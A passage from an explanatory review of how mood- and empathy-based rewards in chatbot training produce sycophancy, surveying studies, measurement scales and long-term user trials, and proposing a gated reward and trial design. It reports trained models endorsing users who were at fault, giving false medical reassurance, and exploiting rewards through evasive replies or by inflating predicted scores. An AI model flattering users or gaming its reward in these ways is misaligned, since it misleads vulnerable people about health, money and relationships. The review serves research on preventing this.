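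The original model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault, telling them they weren't in the wrong and naming no fault of theirs. After training without validation-seekers, the rate was 34% to 36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of users who were validation-seekers raised the rate by 3 to 4 points. RLVER's usual mix, with 24.6% validation-seekers, was enough to raise the rate, though the size of the increase varied between training runs.

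Asking for honesty hardly helped. Across the six runs with RLVER's mix or a half-and-half mix, endorsement of posters at fault rose by 12.7 points when they made no request and by 11.1 points when they asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong. The model could still distinguish posters at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it endorsed both more readily. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a lower threshold for everyone. The model couldn't identify who wanted validation, so it learned a compromise that also affected people who wanted the truth.

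When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model behaved more like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It endorsed at least 96% of validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault. Among other users, it endorsed those at fault less often than the original model had. Stating the goal therefore concentrated the flattery on users who wanted it, whereas hiding the goal had spread it across all users.

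Replacing the mood score with a judge model's rating of the whole conversation reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Among posters at fault who asked for honesty, the difference between training with half the users seeking validation and training with none was 13.1 points with the judge and 17.4 with the mood score. The judge's instructions didn't mention agreement, but the judge could read the simulated users' reactions, so their preference for validation probably influenced its ratings.

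### Penalising replies that match the user's emotion

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose a penalty for replies that echo the user's feelings. They worry that a chatbot which mirrors a teenager's anxiety will make exaggerated fears seem like facts. Their reward is

R = R_helpful − λ × max(0, sim(E(x), E(y)) − τ)

Here E turns the user's message x and the reply y into vectors that represent their sentiment, and sim is the cosine similarity between them. The penalty applies only above the threshold τ. Jiao and colleagues suggest λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, so a similarity of 0.8 would give a penalty of 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05. The table shows the penalty for possible replies to the widower, using invented similarities.

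| Reply | Similarity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "It's unbearable. Nothing will ever be right without her." | 0.95 | 0.065 |
| The kind and accurate reply | 0.80 | 0.050 |
| "A short break is fine. Many people take one." | 0.20 | 0 |
| "You'll be absolutely fine!" | −0.50 | 0 |

The formula penalises the first reply, which deepens his despair. It could also discourage a model from matching a user's anger, one of the faults in the withdrawn GPT-4o update. But it also penalises the kind reply for sounding sad about a death. It penalises neither falsehood, because it compares only emotional tone and ignores the false belief about the pills. If the helpfulness scores were equal, GRPO would favour the falsehoods, whose tone differs from his, over the kind reply.

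The proposal also includes a separate feedback model that would favour replies that distinguish feelings from facts. It could flag the calm falsehood if it detected the medical error. Another component would switch the model to a more detached style when the user is very emotional. For the widower, this would remove warmth just when he needs it. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a detached model could respond insensitively to trauma or self-harm, and they call for strict safety overrides. They present no experiment, so their suggested values of λ and τ are only a starting point.

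### Scoring empathy and endorsement separately

A more direct approach is to score a reply separately for its warmth and for whether it endorses something false or unjustified. Some existing measures mix the two. *FIGS* (2026), a text benchmark, uses pairs of replies that are equally warm but reach different conclusions. In one case, a user has a health rule that shuts out a baby's grandparents but makes exceptions for relatives who "tried". One reply points out the inconsistency and the other agrees with the user. The validation measure from ELEPHANT, an earlier benchmark, flagged 100% of the justified replies and 96% of the unjustified ones, while the judge model in *FIGS* distinguished between them.

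Zhang and colleagues also found that their judge models could tell warmth from endorsement. Of 52 replies that a human annotator said were warm and also named the poster's fault, the models labelled only seven as endorsements. On replies where two annotators agreed, the models matched them at least 96% of the time.

However, if the reward penalises only endorsement, a model can avoid the penalty by being evasive. The table below adds an evasive reply to the three given at the start: "Losing her must touch everything. How have you been sleeping?" Empathy here is a judge's score for the reply's wording, separate from the user's mood.

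| Reply | Empathy | Endorses the false belief | States the risk | Empathy minus endorsement | Empathy, paid only if the risk is stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reassurance | 0.8 | Yes (1) | No | −0.2 | 0 |
| Cold correction | 0.1 | No (0) | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Kind and accurate | 0.9 | No (0) | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Evasive | 0.9 | No (0) | No | 0.9 | 0 |

Subtracting endorsement penalizes the false reassurance but gives the evasive reply full marks. The gate fixes this by checking whether the reply contains what the user needs to know. A designer would still want a separate factual reward, since the gate scores the cold correction only 0.1 higher than the false reassurance. The gate should apply only when there is a fact the user needs, and not, for example, when a man says that he misses his wife.

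Shapira and colleagues propose a more limited penalty. They subtract λ from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief, and choose λ so that training doesn't make agreement more common than in the reference model. In the earlier example, a λ of 0.2 cancels the mood advantage and keeps the false reassurance at 20%. This is the smallest correction that prevents an increase, but it doesn't remove the mistakes the model already made. It also requires detecting agreement and knowing that the belief is false. Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalty is optimal in their idealised setting, but they didn't train a model with it.

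Zhang and colleagues trained with penalties on endorsement, but the results were unreliable. They first penalised endorsement of users who wanted reflection or analysis. Endorsement fell in one run and rose in another, while a third run did better in its training setting but worse on new posts from people who asked for honesty. A later version that took account of whether the user was at fault eliminated endorsement in one run, reduced it in another and failed in the third. The researchers don't recommend these penalties as a fix, and suggest checking the mix of simulated users or adding users who reward the model for challenging them. Separate scores already help find the problem, but nobody in these studies has shown that they reliably prevent it during training.

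### What a face or a voice could add

A text model can detect loneliness only from a user's words or background information. A model with a microphone and camera may pick up signs of loneliness or distress in every turn, including signs the user is trying to hide. If people who sound distressed also tend to reward reassurance, their voices could serve as the same kind of cue as the background descriptions in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Training could then produce a model that flatters distressed users while remaining candid with calm ones. The text-only results make this plausible but don't show that it happens.

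A brief search found no study that kept the user's words the same and varied the emotion in their voice or face. *PENDULUM* (2025) tests whether models contradict an image to agree with the user, and *Flattery in Motion* (2025) tests whether users can persuade models to abandon correct answers about a video. In both, the pressure comes from the user's words. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) gets closer by changing the sound of spoken questions. Background noise had no consistent effect, while models agreed slightly too readily with faster speech and slightly less with slower speech.

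Such an experiment looks feasible, since ParaS2S already uses recordings of the same sentence spoken with different emotions. Researchers could record "A few weeks off won't hurt, will it?" in a calm voice and a tearful one, then count how often a model agrees with each.

Basing part of the reward on the user's facial expression would add another risk, because facial analysis can misread emotion. In the user study *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), facial analysis matched people's actual emotional states about 23.8% of the time, compared with 45% for analysis of their words. The facial system tended to mistake concentration for anger or disgust. If the widower frowned while taking in the warning about a stroke, the reward could count his frown as displeasure and make the model less likely to give such a warning again.

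## Testing whether a trained model deserves more trust

Training a model with a new reward usually raises that reward, but the increase does not by itself show that users have better grounds for relying on the model. The table lists four kinds of evidence on whether they do, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The judge used in training | Whether training raised the score | Every flaw the model learned to exploit |
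| A judge not used in training | Gains that only the training judge recognises | Mistakes both judges make, and anything neither was shown |
| Experts who don't know which model replied | Bad advice, missed danger, poor judgment | Rare failures, and what the user does next |
| Outcomes for real users over weeks | Changed decisions, relationships and dependence | Which reply caused the change, and harm that appears later |

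MultiMood's evaluation covered only the second row and part of the third, because its human raters saw no video and did not assess truth or privacy. A judge not used in training can also compare replies to the same request from before and after training, as in the newly rewarded failure rate, to find damage that doesn't show up in an average.

Experts are harder to fool than a judge model, but they disagree, as the 71–77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians showed. Suppose each judgment is simply "acceptable" or "unacceptable", a right answer exists, and clinicians err independently at the same rate e. Two of them then agree with probability

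(1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 74% implies that each clinician is wrong about 15% of the time. A majority vote of three would be wrong about 6% of the time, so three opinions per reply are worth paying for. The vote doesn't correct mistakes the clinicians share, such as misjudging a tearful user because they read only a transcript. OpenAI's accounts of its clinicians' assessments don't describe tests with speech or video.

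### What users' ratings miss

Asking users is cheaper than hiring clinicians, and users know things about their own lives that no expert does. But they can prefer a reply that leaves them worse informed about themselves. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them at fault. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past in an eight-turn text chat. The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply,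 in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined, tone varied | Imagined, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to come back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

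A reward based on any of the last three rows would have favoured the sycophantic replies. The type of reply also affected what participants wrote to the other person in the conflict: 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

A warm tone had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or on their willingness to make amends. This suggests that reward design can keep a model friendly as long as the model doesn't endorse the wrong thing. Telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't protect their judgment.

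The experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The measured differences therefore combine the effects of endorsement and disapproval. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some people who left more certain may have been right.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added the missing neutral model. They used a second language-model call to remove validating language from its replies. The team includes all three people who wrote the warmth study. In one experiment, 500 people chatted briefly with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o. Most (54.6%) wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were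 no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

Some users notice flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments, and found people testing ChatGPT with deliberately weak business ideas or comparing its answers with another model's. They also found that people dealing with trauma or isolation often wanted affirming replies and felt that these helped. Forum posts can't show whether the replies did help, but they suggest that ratings may be least informative for distressed users, who may value affirmation most and have the fewest friends who would disagree with the model.

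### The Social Sycophancy Scale

Many emotional conversations have no correct answer to check a reply against, so testers need a way to recognise flattery from the reply itself. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire developed with 877 people, who read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The final version has eight statements, each scored from 1 to 5, and the overall score is their average.

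The statements fall into three groups. The last two columns show how strongly each group's score correlated with how empathetic and how trustworthy raters found the chatbot, in two separate samples.

| Group | What raters assess | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical Agreement | Supporting the user's view, without disagreeing or questioning assumptions | 0.34 / 0.34 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery, eagerness to please, trying to win favour | 0.09 / −0.06 | −0.26 / −0.34 |
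| Excitement | Enthusiasm about the conversation and about engaging with the user | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.24 / 0.25 |

Raters distrusted grovelling but not agreement. A model trained on users' trust could therefore learn to drop the compliments and keep agreeing.

To validate the scale, Rehani and colleagues used chatbots instructed either to flatter and agree with the user or to challenge them. The flattering chatbots averaged 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70 in one sample, and 3.94 and 2.92 in a second. They also used the second sample to test whether the eight answers form three groups. The fit was acceptable on most measures, but one measure of error, the RMSEA, was 0.11, just above the usual limit of 0.10. It fell to 0.08 when the analysis allowed for the similar wording of two statements about disagreement.

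Three language models then applied the scale to 838 conversations. Their ratings also separated the two kinds of chatbot, with gaps of 2.0 to 2.4 points, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 in human ratings. That makes the models convenient for screening, but they may exaggerate differences. Each model rated each conversation only once, and the paper doesn't report how closely the models matched people on individual conversations. It also lists different versions of the three models in different places, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

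A larger problem for reward design is that the scale doesn't account for whether the user is right. Suppose the widower who stopped his blood thinners says, "I'm going to ring the pharmacist today." A model that simply agrees gets the maximum score for Uncritical Agreement, the same score it would get for telling him that a few weeks without them won't hurt. If a developer subtracted this score from the reward, the model could learn to disagree with users who are right. The scale works better as a test, on conversations where experts have decided which users deserve agreement.

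### What happens to users over several weeks

In the best-known trial that includes speech, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). Three groups used text, three used a neutral voice and three used an engaging voice. In each set of three, one group discussed personal topics, one discussed impersonal topics and one discussed whatever they liked. The team measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

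Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. An earlier analysis found somewhat better results with the engaging voice, but the revised version doesn't support that. In every group, people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. They chose how much to use it, so the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or growing loneliness may have made them use it more.

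Automatic classifiers found signs that the chatbot ignored the user's boundaries in 14.2% of messages with the engaging voice and 3.2% with text. Fang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the spoken version cut people off before they finished a thought. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that test results from a model's text version hold for its voice version.

Averages over a whole group can also dilute an effect. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial with the same three-by-three design, in which the researchers asked people to chat for at least five minutes a day. Emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations in the personal-topic groups and 9.6% in the open-ended ones, so most conversations were about something else.

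Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's behaviour more directly. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user through humour, personal disclosures and claims of feeling. They added or subtracted this direction in different amounts to make five versions, from distant to very friendly. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

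In the first session, people rated the friendlier models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4. They never found these models more helpful, yet they reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship. After a month, the friendlier models had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

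A developer who based a reward on ratings collected after one conversation would overestimate how much people will enjoy the model later. Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to like the model less while missing it more. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one, and one for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. The liking and missing scores come from questionnaires, so this pattern is an early warning sign of dependence, not a diagnosis.

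Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effects of sycophancy in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Three groups had 12 text conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, and a fourth had none. People who used the sycophantic model ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent just as much time with other people. The difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The researchers also chose topics in which users were considering something unwise, so ordinary use might have less effect. A single conversation could not have revealed the difference, and users' own ratings of the chatbot favored the sycophantic model.

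A trial needs a control group even to track a single model, because people change as they get used to chatbots. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people relationship advice over five days, from models with or without information about them. Feelings of closeness and perceived usefulness changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not the model was personalised. Without a control group, a developer comparing users before and after could easily have attributed the change to personalisation.

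Longer studies are rarer and provide weaker evidence. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up heavy or intimate use reported slightly lower well-being, and spending less time with others statistically accounted for most of the link. But the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so it can't establish which came first.

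*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a well-being app for students, reports very slight improvements in loneliness and belonging compared with the control group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which companion chatbots temporarily relieved loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. In another experiment, texting a randomly chosen person every day helped more than texting a chatbot, although the two people had first met face to face. Whether a chatbot helps depends a great deal on what the user would otherwise have been doing.

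None of these studies reports testing a model that watches the user's face.

### Rewarding what happens later

If early approval is a poor guide, developers could train on later outcomes. *Position*, from August 2026, argues that developers should offer at least one optional mode whose goal is long-term well-being. Users would choose among a "concierge" who does what they ask, a "collaborator" who thinks with them and a "coach" who challenges them. The model would briefly explain why it disagreed, and the user could overrule it.

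The paper proposes three sources of reward, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is a score for behaviours in a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective. The second is a model that predicts the eventual outcome partway through a conversation. The third is to follow up days or weeks later and favour conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

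The prediction model could help with the honest warning that a mood score punishes. Recall the lonely man who was about to send his savings to a woman he had met online. Let V be the predicted chance that he will be better off in a month. Each reply earns the change in V, and when the follow-up arrives, the last step earns the real outcome minus the last prediction. With invented numbers:

| Step | V before | V after, or outcome | Reward |
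|---|---|---|---|
| Listens | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| Warns him | 0.35 | 0.60 | +0.25 |
| Helps him check | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Follow-up finds he kept his money | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 |

The warning now gets the highest reward of the three replies, even though it hurt him. The rewards add up to 0.70, which is the real outcome minus the starting prediction. Conversations that start from the same point have the same starting prediction, so their totals rank them by what really happened, and a bad prediction can only misplace credit within a conversation. If the developer skips the follow-up and trains on V alone, that protection disappears, because the model can then increase its reward by raising V's prediction without improving the real outcome.

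The most obvious of several problems with the idea is delay. The model may have changed several times before the outcome is known, and a job loss or a new friendship in the meantime can affect the outcome far more than one conversation does.

Follow-up also requires linking what people told the model in confidence with what happened to them afterwards. *Position* recommends collecting as little data as possible, with consent. But people who agree to answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a model harms 10% of its users, and 50% of the harmed users reply to the survey, compared with 80% of the others. Harmed users then make up only 6.5% of the replies, so the survey understates the rate of harm by about a third.

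Paternalism is harder to fix with better data. A coach that pushes people towards what its designers consider a good life could be manipulative even if it never lies. It helps if people choose the coach themselves, though according to the paper, defaults and labels can still steer them.

There is also no agreement about what to measure. Some philosophers identify well-being with pleasure, while others, following Aristotle, emphasise living and acting well. The widower might be calmer if nobody mentioned his pills, healthier if he took them, and freer if he decided for himself after hearing the risks. Regret isn't a neutral measure either, because a sycophantic model can lower it. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments became surer that they were right, and someone who never doubts a decision won't report regretting it. Reporting comfort, understanding, health and relationships separately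 is safer than adding them into one well-being score.

### A test for a new reward

The gate suggested for the widower gives the model credit for empathy only if it also states the risk he needs to hear about. To test whether the gate works, a developer should compare the gated model with a control that has the same starting weights, prompts, number of updates and KL penalty, but is rewarded for empathy and facts without the gate. Comparing the gated model only with the starting model would mix the effect of the gate with the effect of the rest of the training. Each version needs at least three training runs, because earlier attempts to penalise endorsement worked in some runs and failed in others.

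The main test would present conflicting cues by adding video to the calm and tearful recordings suggested earlier for the widower's question. Actors say "A few weeks off won't hurt, will it?" with a calm or tearful voice and a calm or tearful face, in all four combinations. They then repeat all four with "I'm fine" or "I can't cope" as an opening line, so that the words can also contradict the voice and face. The medical facts stay the same in every version. The user should be right in about half of the scenarios, to catch a model that has merely learned to disagree.

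The table shows how often two models might endorse the false belief, with invented results.

| Model | Voice and face calm | Only voice tearful | Only face tearful | Both tearful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| New reward | 3% | 9% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

The averages are identical, but the new model has become more honest with calm users and less honest with tearful ones. A tearful voice raises its error rate by 6 points (from an average of 4% to 10%), compared with 1 point for the control. A tearful face raises it by 2 points, again compared with 1 point for the control. The developer would learn that the gate had failed for distressed users and that the voice was the main trigger.

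At least two judge models from outside the project should score the replies, using the full recording and seeing the replies in random order without system names. Before relying on a judge, the developer can test it by pairing the same reply with the calm recording and then the tearful one. If "Glad to hear it!" gets the same score both times, the judge's score doesn't reflect the emotional cue. Three clinicians should then assess each reply in a sample that includes every reply on which the judges disagreed. The clinicians should also see the recording, but not know which model wrote the reply. The developer should publish the clinicians' scores and how closely they agreed, and count the requests that the control handled well and the new model handled badly.

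Only a model that passes these tests should be tested with volunteers, and people in crisis shouldn't be randomly assigned to an unproven one. Running a pilot before the main trial is worth the delay. In Akbulut and colleagues' two-day pilot, the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotion in a conversation, and the researchers changed its instructions before the main trial.

In the trial, researchers would randomly assign people to the control or the new model for four weeks, then contact them again after three months and a year. They should ask participants how they felt about the model and check what they did, including whether they saw the doctor, repaired the friendship or kept the money. They should also record how much time participants spent with other people and how much they used and depended on the model.

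Such effects are likely to be small, so the trial has to be large. For a standardised difference d between two groups, the usual approximation for the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. A difference of 0.20, the size of the drop in social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, requires 392 people per group. If 16% drop out, as in that trial's chatbot groups, the developer has to recruit about 470. If only 37% can be reached after a year, as with the Character.AI users, the figure is about 1,060, and an effect half as large would need four times as many.
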